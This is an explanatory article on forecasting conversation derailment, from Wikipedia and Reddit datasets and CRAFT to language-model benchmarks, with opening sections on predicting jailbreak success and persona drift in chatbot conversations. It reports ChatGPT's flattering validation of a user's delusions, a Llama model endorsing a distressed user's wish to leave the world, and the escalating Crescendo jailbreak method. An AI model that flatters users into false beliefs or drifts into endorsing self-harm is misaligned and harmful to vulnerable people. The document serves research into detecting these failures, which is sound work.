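# Forecasting when a long conversation will push a language model off its intended behaviour

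## What it means to forecast a conversation

Conversational forecasting is the task of estimating, during a conversation, whether some event will happen later in it. The field took shape from 2018 onwards around online discussions between people, where the event was usually derailment, in which a civil conversation turns into a personal attack. By 2026 researchers had applied the idea to conversations between a person and a language model. There the event is a failure of the model, which either produces content its developer meant it to refuse or moves away from the character its developer gave it. A system that makes these estimates is called a forecaster, and the conversation so far is called the prefix.

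On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi, starting a conversation that ended badly. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what followed. After 36 messages, ChatGPT told him, "You've just pierced the veil." By 15 May, Brooks was writing to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, using material ChatGPT had drafted, to warn them that he had broken modern cryptography. On 24 May he described his theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being real close to zero, and he stopped believing in it. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, reports that the conversation took 300 hours over 21 days and that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times.

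Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who reviewed the transcript for those reporters, placed the turning point very early, when ChatGPT praised Brooks's passing remark about two-dimensional approaches to a four-dimensional world. She made that judgement in hindsight. Someone reading only the first few messages would have seen a curious question and a rather gushing answer, and plenty of harmless conversations presumably contain both. A forecaster has to distinguish those conversations from the ones that will go wrong, without knowing how they end.

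### Three events

"This conversation will go wrong" can refer to at least three different events. The first is a jailbreak attempt, in which the user tries to get the model to produce content it would normally refuse. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which may look harmless. Whether an attempt is under way is a fact about the present that the user already knows and the forecaster has to infer.

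Whether the attempt will succeed is a separate question, because the answer depends on the model as well as the user. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) studies only this question. All 7,525 of its conversations are attacks in which one language model tries to extract forbidden content from another using Crescendo, a method that escalates in small steps and backs up when a step fails. The attacks succeed 69.6% of the time, and the forecaster tries to predict which ones will.

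The third event is unintended persona drift, in which the model moves away from its trained character because of what the conversation is about. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from deliberate jailbreaks and from users who slowly escalate. In one of their case studies, a simulated user in emotional distress talks to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model's early replies are cautious statements about providing assistance. Towards the end, the user speaks of leaving the world behind, and the model endorses the wish. A search for hostile intent would find none in this conversation or in Brooks's.

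Studies do not always distinguish attempted jailbreaks from successful ones. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first defines its system as inferring whether jailbreak intent is present, and shortly afterwards as predicting whether the model will eventually comply. These definitions give different answers for every attack that fails. On Ozmen and Majumdar's data, a perfect detector of intent would flag all 7,525 conversations, but roughly 2,300 of those flags would be wrong as forecasts of success. Those 2,300 flags would be useful to a company that wants to find attackers, but false alarms for one that wants to know when its model is about to comply.

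### Forecasting and detection

In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) contrasted their forecaster with the many existing detectors for hate speech, harassment and personal attacks, which identify an offensive comment once somebody has posted it. Most safety filters for language models work similarly, scoring each message or reply by itself.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes running OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that assign labels to text, over Brooks's transcript months after the conversation ended. They flagged ChatGPT's messages repeatedly. According to Futurism, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. But the figure comes from a single conversation that was already known to have ended badly, so it doesn't show how often the same classifiers would flag conversations that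 end well. A label on the current message also doesn't estimate what will follow.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a system that resembles forecasting. It keeps a running score throughout a conversation and halts the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. However, it aims to stop at the exact turn when the model's reply becomes unsafe, checking each reply before the user sees it and withholding any that fails. The scheme counts stopping any sooner as overly conservative, whereas the designer of a forecaster wants an earlier warning. The paper also describes a version that judges the user's message before the model replies. That version detects the first malicious request, which is only an attempt, instead of the first unsafe reply, which means an attempt has succeeded.

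### The formal task

After each message the forecaster produces a probability:

p_t = P(event | first t messages)

The forecaster raises an alert when its risk estimate, p_t, exceeds a threshold T. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, define the task this way and choose T beforehand as the value that gives the highest accuracy on a held-out set of conversations. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, point out that this procedure combines two tasks, estimating the risk and deciding whether to warn. A fixed threshold hardly handles the second, since it triggers a warning as soon as the estimate is high enough, even when the next message might calm things down.

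The unit of an online discussion is the comment, a single post, while the unit of a conversation with a model is the turn, which is one user message and the model's reply. Yan and colleagues end the prefix partway through a turn, after the user's message, so that an alert can still block the reply.

The probability can come from several kinds of evidence. Most of the derailment forecasters that Tran and colleagues compare are fine-tuned language models, meaning that researchers took an already trained model and trained it further on a smaller set of examples to make it good at one task. Other forecasters use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, usually so that similar texts get similar lists. Ozmen and Majumdar convert each message into a list of up to 4,096 numbers and treat the conversation as a path through the resulting space.

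Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can use its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, as both Lu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues do. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message to instruct the model how to behave. Lu and colleagues used system prompts to make models play 275 different roles, but left them out of their drift experiments so that any movement would be away from the model's default character.

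### The unknown end

An ordinary text classifier receives a complete document and gives one answer. A forecaster does not know how long the conversation will last, or whether and at which message the event will occur. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil called this problem the unknown horizon. Earlier studies had mostly avoided it in one of two ways. Some used all the messages up to the event, which requires knowing when the event happens. Others used a fixed number of messages, often from the start.

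One of their examples shows the trouble with fixed windows. Two Wikipedia editors argue about the dates of a Belgian political crisis, and the conversation later derails. None of the first six comments is outright offensive. The tension comes from the third comment through the sixth, where one editor repeatedly asks for sources and the other gives dismissive answers. A forecaster that read only the first two comments would miss this pattern. A window of ten comments can be too long, because if an attack comes at the fifth comment, the forecaster would see it before making a prediction.

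After every message, the forecaster therefore has to choose whether to warn now or wait for more evidence. That evidence may not come in time, because the next message may be the attack.

The labels in a dataset record whether each conversation ended in an attack, but not whether it was already heading towards one at comment 3. Tran and colleagues consider labels for each comment difficult or even impossible to obtain, because people would have to make a highly subjective judgement every time. Researchers usually train a forecaster on conversations cut off just before the last comment, then use it to produce an estimate after every comment in a new conversation. Kim and colleagues argue that this teaches models to recognise immediate tension but little about how conversations develop over a longer stretch.

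### Scoring a whole conversation

Because each conversation has many estimates but only one label, researchers need a rule for deciding whether the forecaster was right. The standard rule treats a single alert at any point as a prediction that the event will happen, and the absence of alerts as a prediction that it will not. A prediction that the event will happen is correct only if the alert comes before the event.

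Suppose a forecaster with T = 0.6 reads an online discussion and gives these estimates, which are invented for illustration:

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_t | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | attack |

The first alert comes at comment 3 and the attack at comment 7, so the conversation is a true positive with a lead of 7 − 3 = 4. Lead, known as the horizon in the online-discussion literature, is the number of comments or turns between the first alert and the event. The dip to 0.50 at comment 4 and the second crossing at comment 6 do not affect the score.

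Suppose instead that the first six comments are identical, but the seventh is an apology and the conversation stays calm. The forecaster produces the same numbers, but the alert at comment 3 is now a false positive. The estimate may still have been good, because if a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, 35 out of every 100 conversations to which it gives 0.65 will turn out fine. Raising the threshold to T = 0.68 delays the first alert to comment 6, which reduces the lead to 1 in the version with the attack and leaves the calm version a false positive. At T = 0.75 there is no alert, so the calm version becomes a true negative and the attack becomes a false negative, an event that the forecaster missed.

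The rule makes false alerts more likely in long conversations, because every message is another chance for one. If each check on a calm conversation had an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one alert would be about 14% over three comments and 40% over ten. Successive estimates share most of their evidence, so the real increase should be less steep, but the chance still rises with length. The rule also gives no credit to a forecaster that revises its forecast, which Tran and colleagues' recovery metric addresses.

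For conversations with a model, Yan and colleagues replace the attack with the compliance point, which is the first turn at which a majority of independent safety classifiers flag the model's reply as harmful. The lead is the turn number of the compliance point minus that of the first alert, so a negative lead means the alert came too late. A lead of zero can still be useful in their set-up, because the alert arrives before the harmful reply and can stop it. In an online discussion, an alert on the attacking comment comes too late to stop it, because the comment has already been posted.

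### The metrics

Nearly all of these studies report metrics calculated from the four outcomes. In another invented case, 100 of 200 conversations derail. The forecaster raises an alert in time in 75 of the conversations that derail, but it also raises one in 35 of the 100 that stay calm.

| Metric | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all conversations that the forecaster gets right | 140 of 200, or 70% |
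| Precision | Share of conversations with an alert in which the event follows | 75 of 110, or 68% |
| Recall | Share of conversations with the event in which the alert comes in time | 75 of 100, or 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of conversations without the event in which the forecaster raises an alert | 35 of 100, or 35% |

Many papers also report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is 71% here. Precision and accuracy also depend on the base rate, which is how common the event is among the conversations the forecaster will process.

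All of these numbers change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on any single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A forecaster scores each conversation many times, so researchers must first choose which score to compare, such as the highest p_t or the estimate after a set number of turns. AUROC does not measure lead.

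Any metric can mislead when read alone. A system that raised an alert on the first message of every conversation in Ozmen and Majumdar's data would have an accuracy of 69.6%, almost the same as the forecaster in the example above, and a recall of 100%. It would also have the longest possible lead, because researchers average lead only over the events a forecaster predicts correctly. But its false positive rate would be 100%, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because every conversation would get the same score.

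## The first datasets and forecasters, 2018 to 2019

Before 2018, most tools for dealing with abuse in online discussions detected it rather than forecasting it. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built such a detector in *Ex Machina* for Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They paid crowdworkers to label about 116,000 comments as attacks or harmless, with at least ten workers reading each comment. The classifier they trained on these labels was about as accurate as three crowdworkers pooling their judgements, so they ran it over Wikipedia's archive of 63 million comments.

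The classifier scored each comment without the discussion around it. Even so, the results suggested that attacks come in clusters. Of the comments directly before or after an attack, 15.6% were attacks too, compared with 0.7% of those next to a harmless comment. Moderators warned or blocked the attacker within a week in fewer than a fifth of cases. Wulczyn and colleagues thought that one attack might trigger another, in which case early moderation could do a disproportionate amount of good.

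A moderator needs a forecast to step in before the first attack, and a few researchers had already tried something similar. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied Diplomacy, a war game in which players form alliances by exchanging messages and often break them. They compared alliances that ended in betrayal with lasting ones of similar length at a similar stage of the game. Their classifier, using only the messages, was right 57% of the time, against 52% for chance. The signs had to be subtle, because any obvious one would have warned the victim. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting alliances. They also seemed slightly more polite than their victims, but that difference was not statistically significant.

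In *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram*, Liu, Guberman and colleagues (2018) used a run of harmless comments on an Instagram post to predict whether a hostile one would appear at least ten hours later. Their AUROC was 0.82, but the set-up may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later pointed out that the method relies on knowing when the hostile comment will arrive. Posts with and without hostile comments also differed in ways that could account for some of the classifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the first group by searching for profanities and similar keywords, and chose the second from posts without those keywords. The first group averaged 37 comments per post and the second 17.

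### Matched pairs from Wikipedia

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) designed a dataset to give a classifier fewer such shortcuts. They wanted conversations that began civilly and ended with one of the first two participants attacking someone else in the discussion. This excluded vandals and trolls from outside the discussion, whom editors can more easily ignore.

"Conversations Gone Awry" started with about 50 million conversations reconstructed from the edit history of English Wikipedia. Only about 1% of comments are attacks, so reading conversations at random would have turned up very few. To find candidates, the paper used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A conversation was a candidate for derailment if its third or a later comment scored at least 0.6 and every comment before that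 scored below 0.4. It was a candidate for the calm group if every comment scored below 0.4.

The researchers checked some of the candidates themselves and found 232 that clearly began civilly and ended in an attack. Perspective sometimes gave high scores to sarcasm or to friendly swearing between editors, so the researchers had crowdworkers vet the remaining candidates in two stages.

In the first stage, three workers read each conversation, decided whether the highlighted last comment was a personal attack, and identified its target. Zhang and colleagues kept a conversation only if all three saw an attack on another participant. That left 435 of 3,218 candidates, or about 14%. In the second stage, workers in groups of three checked the comments before the attack, and all the comments in the calm conversations, for anything "rude, insulting, or disrespectful". This stage removed 30 pairs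 of conversations, 24 of them because the derailing conversation contained toxic comments before the attack.

Discussions of politics or religion turn hostile more often than most, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the topic. To control for this, the researchers matched each derailing conversation with a calm one from the same talk page. If there were several matches, they chose the one closest in time, and they discarded any conversation without a match. The final dataset had 1,270 conversations in 635 pairs, with an average length of 4.6 comments.

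Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this strict filtering may have missed subtle attacks, because people reviewed only conversations containing a comment that Perspective had rated toxic. It will also be impossible to extend the dataset by the same method after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the Perspective service.

### Cues in the first exchange

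Both conversations in the researchers' main example concern the Wikipedia article on the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine Soviet hikers died in 1959. In one, an editor asks bluntly why the article leaves out a certain theory and gets a sarcastic question about putting bad sources in articles in reply. In the other, an editor asks whether a newspaper is a reliable source, using phrases such as "it seems" and "I don't think", and gets a direct answer. Both of these exchanges are more or less civil, but the first conversation later ends with a personal attack.

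Zhang and colleagues tried to capture this kind of difference with two sets of features, both taken only from the first comment and the first reply. One set consisted of politeness strategies that linguists had already described. Software analysed the grammar of each sentence to find patterns such as thanks, greetings, "please" and hedges (expressions of uncertainty like "I think" or "it seems"). It also looked for signs of bluntness, including direct questions and sentences that begin with "you". There were 19 of these features for each comment.

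The other set described the purpose of each comment, such as asking for help with an article or disputing a fact. The researchers called these categories prompt types and learned them from a separate collection of unlabelled talk-page conversations. They assumed that comments with the same purpose tend to get similar replies. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues give the examples "Let me know if you agree with this" and "I have been working on creating a new section", which have few words in common but tend to draw similar replies, such as thanks or a promise to take a look.

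The method has four steps:

1. Find phrasings that recur across many comments, such as "let me know", while ignoring words that are specific to a topic.
2. Record which phrasings appear in which replies in a large matrix R, then compress it with a standard technique called singular value decomposition: R ≈ U S Vᵀ. Each row of U is a short list of numbers for one phrasing, and phrasings that appear in similar replies have similar lists.
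3. Record the replies that each phrasing receives in a second matrix, P, and convert it to the same kind of short list: P̂ = P V S⁻¹. Two phrasings now have similar lists if they get similar replies, even if they never appear together.
4. Group the rows of P̂ into clusters. To classify a new comment, average the lists for its phrasings and assign it to the nearest cluster.

The researchers chose six clusters, read examples, and named the clusters factual check, moderation, coordination, casual remark, action statement and opinion. More clusters gave similar accuracy but left too few comments in each type for reliable statistics.

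They compared how often each cue appeared in the two kinds of conversation using the log-odds ratio:

log [ (a / (1 − a)) / (c / (1 − c)) ]

Here *a* is the share of derailing conversations with the cue in a given comment, and *c* is the share of calm ones. The ratio is positive if the cue is more common before derailment, negative if it is more common in calm conversations, and zero if there is no difference. These were the main results:

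| Position | More common before derailment | More common in calm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| First comment | Direct questions; sentences starting with "you"; factual checks | Greetings; gratitude; hedges; coordination; opinions |
| First reply | "You" and other second-person pronouns | Sentences starting with "I" or "we" |

Some of these differences are much better supported than others. Direct questions, opening with "you", greetings and the use of pronouns in the reply all had p-values below 0.001. But factual checks and opinions, and gratitude and one measure of hedging in the first comment, were no longer significant after correcting for the number of cues tested.

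Cues came from both the future attacker and the other editor. When the future attacker started the conversation, the other editor's reply also tended to be more direct than replies in calm conversations and to use "you" more. When the other editor started it, the first comment looked much like the opening of a calm conversation, and the clearer signs appeared once the future attacker replied. Forecasters that use only one participant's messages would therefore miss some of the evidence.

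These findings don't prove that a greeting prevents a fight, because an editor who is already annoyed may be both less likely to say hello and more likely to attack someone later. Zhang and colleagues say that finding the causes would take randomised experiments. Friendly language is also not always a sign of safety. In the Diplomacy study, unusually positive messages were a sign that betrayal was coming, perhaps because the betrayer was overcompensating.

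### Choosing between two conversations

To test how well these cues predicted attacks, the researchers used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to pick which conversation in a pair would end in one, based on the first exchange in each. For each test, they trained the model on pairs from other talk pages, so it could not learn anything specific to the page being tested. Random guessing would be right half the time.

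| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and whether they were anonymous | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| All words, ignoring their order | 56.7% |
| Prompt types | 59.2% |
| Politeness strategies | 60.5% |
| Perspective toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness strategies and prompt types | 61.6% |
| Politeness strategies, prompt types and toxicity scores | 64.9% |
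| Human volunteers, on 100 pairs | 72.0% |

The 50 politeness and prompt features did better than 5,000 features based on individual words, apparently because there were so few conversations to learn from. Small differences in Perspective's toxicity scores also helped, even though every comment in these first exchanges had to score low to be included in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues considered Perspective a somewhat unfair comparison, because it had been trained on many more labelled Wikipedia comments and had also been used to select the data.

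The human result shows that people can partly sense where a conversation is heading, but it is not a precise benchmark. It is the majority vote of three volunteers on pairs that the researchers had checked by hand, and with only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction. The model using politeness and prompt types was right on 80% of the pairs that humans got right, so its features seem to capture some of the cues that people use.

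To check whether the cues worked only when the attack was about to happen, the researchers repeated the test on the 282 pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment. Accuracy on these pairs was 67.4%, while the models based on words and sentiment did no better than chance. So the first exchange contains some information about attacks that come several comments later.

Still, picking which of two conversations will derail is easier than forecasting, because exactly one of them is certain to. A moderator watching a single discussion has no such guarantee. The model also reads only a fixed window, so it never updates its answer after the first reply.

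### How CRAFT works

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil addressed both problems in 2019 with CRAFT, short for Conversational Recurrent Architecture for ForecasTing. It reads one conversation and produces a new estimate after every comment. It learns its features from text instead of using a list of cues chosen by researchers.

Crowdworkers had labelled only a few thousand conversations, and neural networks of this kind usually need far more. However, Wikipedia and Reddit have huge numbers of unlabelled conversations, and developers of early chatbots had already shown how to learn from such data. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil borrowed a chatbot design, trained it to write replies, and then adapted it to forecast attacks.

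CRAFT first turns each comment into a list of numbers. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time while updating a running summary, reads the comment word by word. If w_m is the current word and h_(m−1) is the summary so far, the new summary is:

h_m = f(h_(m−1), w_m)

The summary after the last word represents the whole comment. This part of the system is the comment encoder.

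A second recurrent network, the context encoder, does the same thing one level up. It reads the summaries of the comments in order and keeps a running summary of the conversation. If e_t is the summary of comment t and c_(t−1) is the summary of the conversation before it, then:

c_t = g(c_(t−1), e_t)

CRAFT's context encoder retains information from earlier in the conversation, so the same blunt remark can affect the forecast differently after a friendly exchange than after three dismissive answers.

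During pre-training, a third network, the decoder, learns to generate the next comment word by word from the conversation summary. This requires no labels, because the real next comment is the correct answer. The decoder can only do this well if the encoders retain information about how people respond to each other. The Wikipedia version was pre-trained on a million unlabelled conversations, and the Reddit version on more than 600,000.

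They then added a prediction head, a small three-layer network that converts the summary c_t into the probability p_t. They trained CRAFT on labelled conversations cut off before the last comment, adjusting the encoders as well as the prediction head so that the summaries would be more useful for forecasting attacks.

Pre-training turned out to be essential. When the researchers skipped it and used only the labelled conversations, the system did no better than guessing.

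### Two larger datasets

For this work, the researchers enlarged the Wikipedia dataset from 1,270 conversations to 4,188, using the same annotation method. The original had many short conversations, so they looked for new ones with at least four comments before the attack. They set an upper limit of ten to keep the task manageable for crowdworkers. According to ConvoKit, the Cornell toolkit that distributes the data, the enlarged set has 30,021 comments, or about seven per conversation. Paired conversations still came from the same talk page and also had to be similar in length.

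They took the other dataset from ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its moderators remove comments that break a rule against being rude or hostile to other users. A conversation counted as derailed if moderators removed a comment under this rule and the person who wrote it had already taken part in the conversation. They paired each derailed conversation with another under the same original post. This gave them 6,842 conversations without using crowdworkers.

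Moderator removals are closer to what a forum might want to forecast, because they record its own moderators' decisions. But the labels are less reliable. Moderators may miss hostile comments, so some conversations labelled calm may contain attacks. Nobody checked that the comments before the removed one were civil, either, so the forecaster sometimes gets credit for predicting hostility that has already begun. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil advise reading the ChangeMyView results with extra caution for this reason.

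### What CRAFT achieved

The researchers compared CRAFT with several simpler systems. Two used only the first exchange, one using its words and the other using the politeness and prompt features from the 2018 study. Two more updated their forecasts as the conversation continued, one using all the words so far and the other applying the 2018 features to the latest pair of comments. FPR in the table stands for false positive rate.

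| Forecaster | Wikipedia accuracy | Wikipedia FPR | ChangeMyView accuracy | ChangeMyView FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, first exchange | 56.5% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| 2018 features, first exchange | 58.9% | 39.8% | 54.4% | 39.5% |
| Words, all comments so far | 60.6% | 58.1% | 59.9% | 46.2% |
| 2018 features, latest two comments | 60.6% | 41.2% | 56.8% | 44.6% |
| CRAFT | 66.5% | 44.1% | 63.4% | 50.7% |

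CRAFT was the most accurate on both datasets. It warned of 77.1% of the attacks on Wikipedia and 77.5% of the removals on ChangeMyView, but it raised false alerts in 44.1% of calm Wikipedia conversations and 50.7% of calm ChangeMyView conversations. Tran and colleagues later measured slightly lower accuracies for CRAFT, averaging 64.8% on Wikipedia and 61.8% on ChangeMyView over five runs.

Some of CRAFT's improvement over the 2018 features comes from reading more of the conversation. Applying those features to each new pair of comments, instead of only the first pair, raised accuracy by about two points on both datasets. CRAFT added roughly another six.

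When CRAFT correctly predicted an attack, its first alert came an average of 3 comments ahead on Wikipedia and 4 comments ahead on ChangeMyView. People on these sites often take hours to reply, so this could give moderators a reasonable amount of time to act. On Wikipedia, more than half of the warnings came at least 3 hours before the attack, and 39% came at least 12 hours before. On ChangeMyView, more than half came at least 2 hours before.

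CRAFT remained a standard baseline for years, and *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), a study of derailment on GitHub, still uses it.

### How much the history helps

CRAFT's design rests on the idea that a comment means more when read with the comments before it. To test this, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built a version without the context encoder's memory. This version still produced an estimate after every comment, but based each estimate on that comment alone.

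Removing the memory lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.9% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 57.7% on ChangeMyView. The Wikipedia drop amounts to about 13 of the roughly 840 test conversations, so chance could plausibly explain it. The ChangeMyView drop, nearly 80 of about 1,370, is harder to attribute to chance. Removing the memory also lowered the false positive rate on Wikipedia from 44.1% to 36.9%, but the system missed more attacks.

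The researchers also tested whether the order of the comments mattered. They took conversations in which CRAFT had raised an alert at the third comment or later, shuffled the comments before the one that triggered it, and ran the forecaster again. If CRAFT used only the content of the comments and not their order, the alert would remain. It disappeared in about a fifth of the Wikipedia conversations and 12% of those from ChangeMyView, so order has some influence on CRAFT's forecasts.

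A change in the forecast isn't necessarily an improvement, so they ran a second test to see whether order made CRAFT more accurate. This time they shuffled the comments throughout pre-training, training and testing, which meant that the system never had a chance to learn from their order. The results fell between those of the other two versions, or very close to the version without memory:

| Version | Wikipedia accuracy | ChangeMyView accuracy |
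|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier comments | 64.9% | 57.7% |
| Memory, but comments in random order | 65% | 59.5% |
| Full CRAFT | 66.5% | 63.4% |

Including earlier comments in a random order hardly helped on Wikipedia and added about two points on ChangeMyView. Putting them in the right order added a further 1.5 points on Wikipedia and about four on ChangeMyView. So conversational history seems useful, and much of its value is in the order of the comments. But most of what CRAFT could predict on Wikipedia was visible in individual comments, since the system was about 15 points better than guessing there without memory, compared with 16.5 for full CRAFT.

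A single alert decides the forecast for the whole conversation, so one worrying comment early on can determine the result even in the version without memory, which doesn't use that comment when it assesses later ones. The experiment therefore measures the value of connecting comments to each other, and it doesn't show that the latest comment alone is enough.

### Half the conversations derail

Both datasets contain equal numbers of derailing and calm conversations, which makes it easier to train a forecaster and to compare it with guessing. But Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil point out that derailment is relatively rare in real discussions. They suggest that a practical system would need a higher threshold, and that further work would have to test whether it could still catch enough attacks.

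If 1 in 100 conversations derailed, and CRAFT had the same recall and false positive rate as in the balanced Wikipedia test, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 63.7% in that test. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 would derail, and CRAFT would flag about 77 of them, along with about 4,370 of the 9,900 calm ones.

A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the reduction would have to be very large. To catch half of the attacks at this base rate and have half of its alerts be correct, a forecaster would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% or lower.

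## Larger models and a common benchmark, 2021 to 2025

CRAFT learned how people reply to each other from Wikipedia or Reddit alone. By 2021, researchers could instead start from a language model already trained on much larger and more varied text. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, tried this with Google's BERT. They joined the comments of each conversation into one text, with a marker between comments, and cut it to BERT's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They fine-tuned BERT on the same Wikipedia and ChangeMyView conversations that CRAFT had used.

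F1 rose by about two points on Wikipedia and one on ChangeMyView, but accuracy hardly moved on Wikipedia. Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, list it as 64.7% for BERT and 64.4% for CRAFT. The larger change was in recall, which went from 71.7% to 79.4%. Half of the conversations in these datasets derail, so the false positive rate follows from the other two figures:

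false positive rate = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy

This gives about 50% for BERT and 43% for CRAFT. BERT caught more attacks on Wikipedia mostly because it raised more alerts.

### Training on unfinished conversations

Both systems had trained only on conversations cut off just before the last comment, but a forecaster in use must make an estimate after every comment. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard therefore trained BERT on shorter prefixes too, a method they call dynamic training.

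Ordinary training turns a conversation with six comments followed by an attack into one example, the six comments with the label "attack". Dynamic training adds the first five comments and the first four as separate examples with the same label. The researchers stopped at three prefixes per conversation because using five led to many false alerts. They also gave the longest prefix three times the weight of the shorter ones. They presume this caution was necessary because many derailments show no early signs. If the opening of such a conversation looks like any other, labelling it "attack" trains the model to predict attacks in ordinary conversations.

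On Wikipedia data, dynamic training gave earlier warnings from BERT than ordinary training did, with a small drop in F1 from 69.3% to 68.8%. The share of correct alerts that came only at the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%.

On ChangeMyView, F1 fell from 68.5% to 61.7% and accuracy from 62.0% to 56.5%. The average lead was 4.06 comments, about the same as CRAFT's 4.01. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute the drop to the labels. They ran a toxicity classifier over both datasets and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of ChangeMyView conversations, compared with 0.1% of Wikipedia conversations. If moderators missed an insult in a conversation labelled "calm", ordinary training includes that misleading example once, while dynamic training can include it three times.

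This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by cleaning the data. They had also chosen the number of prefixes and their weights using only Wikipedia conversations, so the settings may have suited ChangeMyView badly for other reasons. Tran and colleagues later returned to ordinary training, which they considered the most effective approach in earlier research.

### Adding time and structure

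Other researchers gave their models information beyond the words. Yuan and Singh (2023), in *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, trained a model to predict whether an attack would come and how far away it was. Altarawneh and colleagues used a graph network, which represents a conversation as a web of connected points instead of a sequence. This let them include the votes that comments received and the relationships between users.

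According to Olpadkar and colleagues, the graph network reached 66.9% accuracy on Wikipedia and 64.7% on ChangeMyView, and a later version with added background knowledge reached 67.4% and 66.6%. These are modest gains over BERT, and it was hard to tell how far to trust them because researchers did not all use the same test.

### Thirteen models on one benchmark

Tran and colleagues found that only some earlier evaluations gave the forecaster the length of the conversation in advance. Some researchers had tuned the alert threshold on held-out data, while others didn't mention tuning it. When Tran and colleagues ran BERT themselves, they got 66.5% on Wikipedia, nearly two points above the 2021 result.

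They built a common evaluation framework and used it to test 13 models, running each five times. Their main dataset is an enlarged version of ChangeMyView that adds conversations up to 2022. They report 19,578 conversations, about three times the original number, while Kim and colleagues report 20,576 for what they describe as the same dataset. The smaller number is probably right, because ConvoKit, which distributes the data, also lists 19,578 conversations, with 116,793 comments.

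Eight of the models are encoders like BERT, which turn a text into numbers that a small added network converts into a probability. Four are generative models, the kind behind chatbots. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned these to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the conversation would derail now or later. A generative model gives every possible next word a score, so they calculated the probability from the scores of those two words:

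p_t = e^(score of "Yes") / (e^(score of "Yes") + e^(score of "No"))

The remaining model is CRAFT. All figures in the table are for the enlarged ChangeMyView set except those in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Lead | Wikipedia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | 64.8% |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | 66.5% |
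| BERT-large | 65.7% | 65.4% | 34.1% | 4.2 | 65.7% |
| SpanBERT-base | 66.4% | 72.0% | 39.3% | 4.4 | 66.7% |
| SpanBERT-large | 67.0% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 4.2 | 67.9% |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 67.9% | 71.4% | 35.7% | 4.2 | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 68.1% | 70.6% | 34.4% | 4.1 | 67.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | 68.2% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 | 68.5% |
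| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | 67.8% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | 69.2% |

Gemma2, from Google, was the most accurate on both datasets. On ChangeMyView, it beat CRAFT by about eight points and cut the false positive rate from 55.5% to 34.2%. On Wikipedia, the gain was only 4.4 points, and the false positive rate fell only from 40.5% to 36.9%. Some of the generative models' advantage may come from their longer inputs. The encoders accept at most 512 tokens and lose the oldest comments of a longer conversation, while the generative models were set up to accept 8,192.

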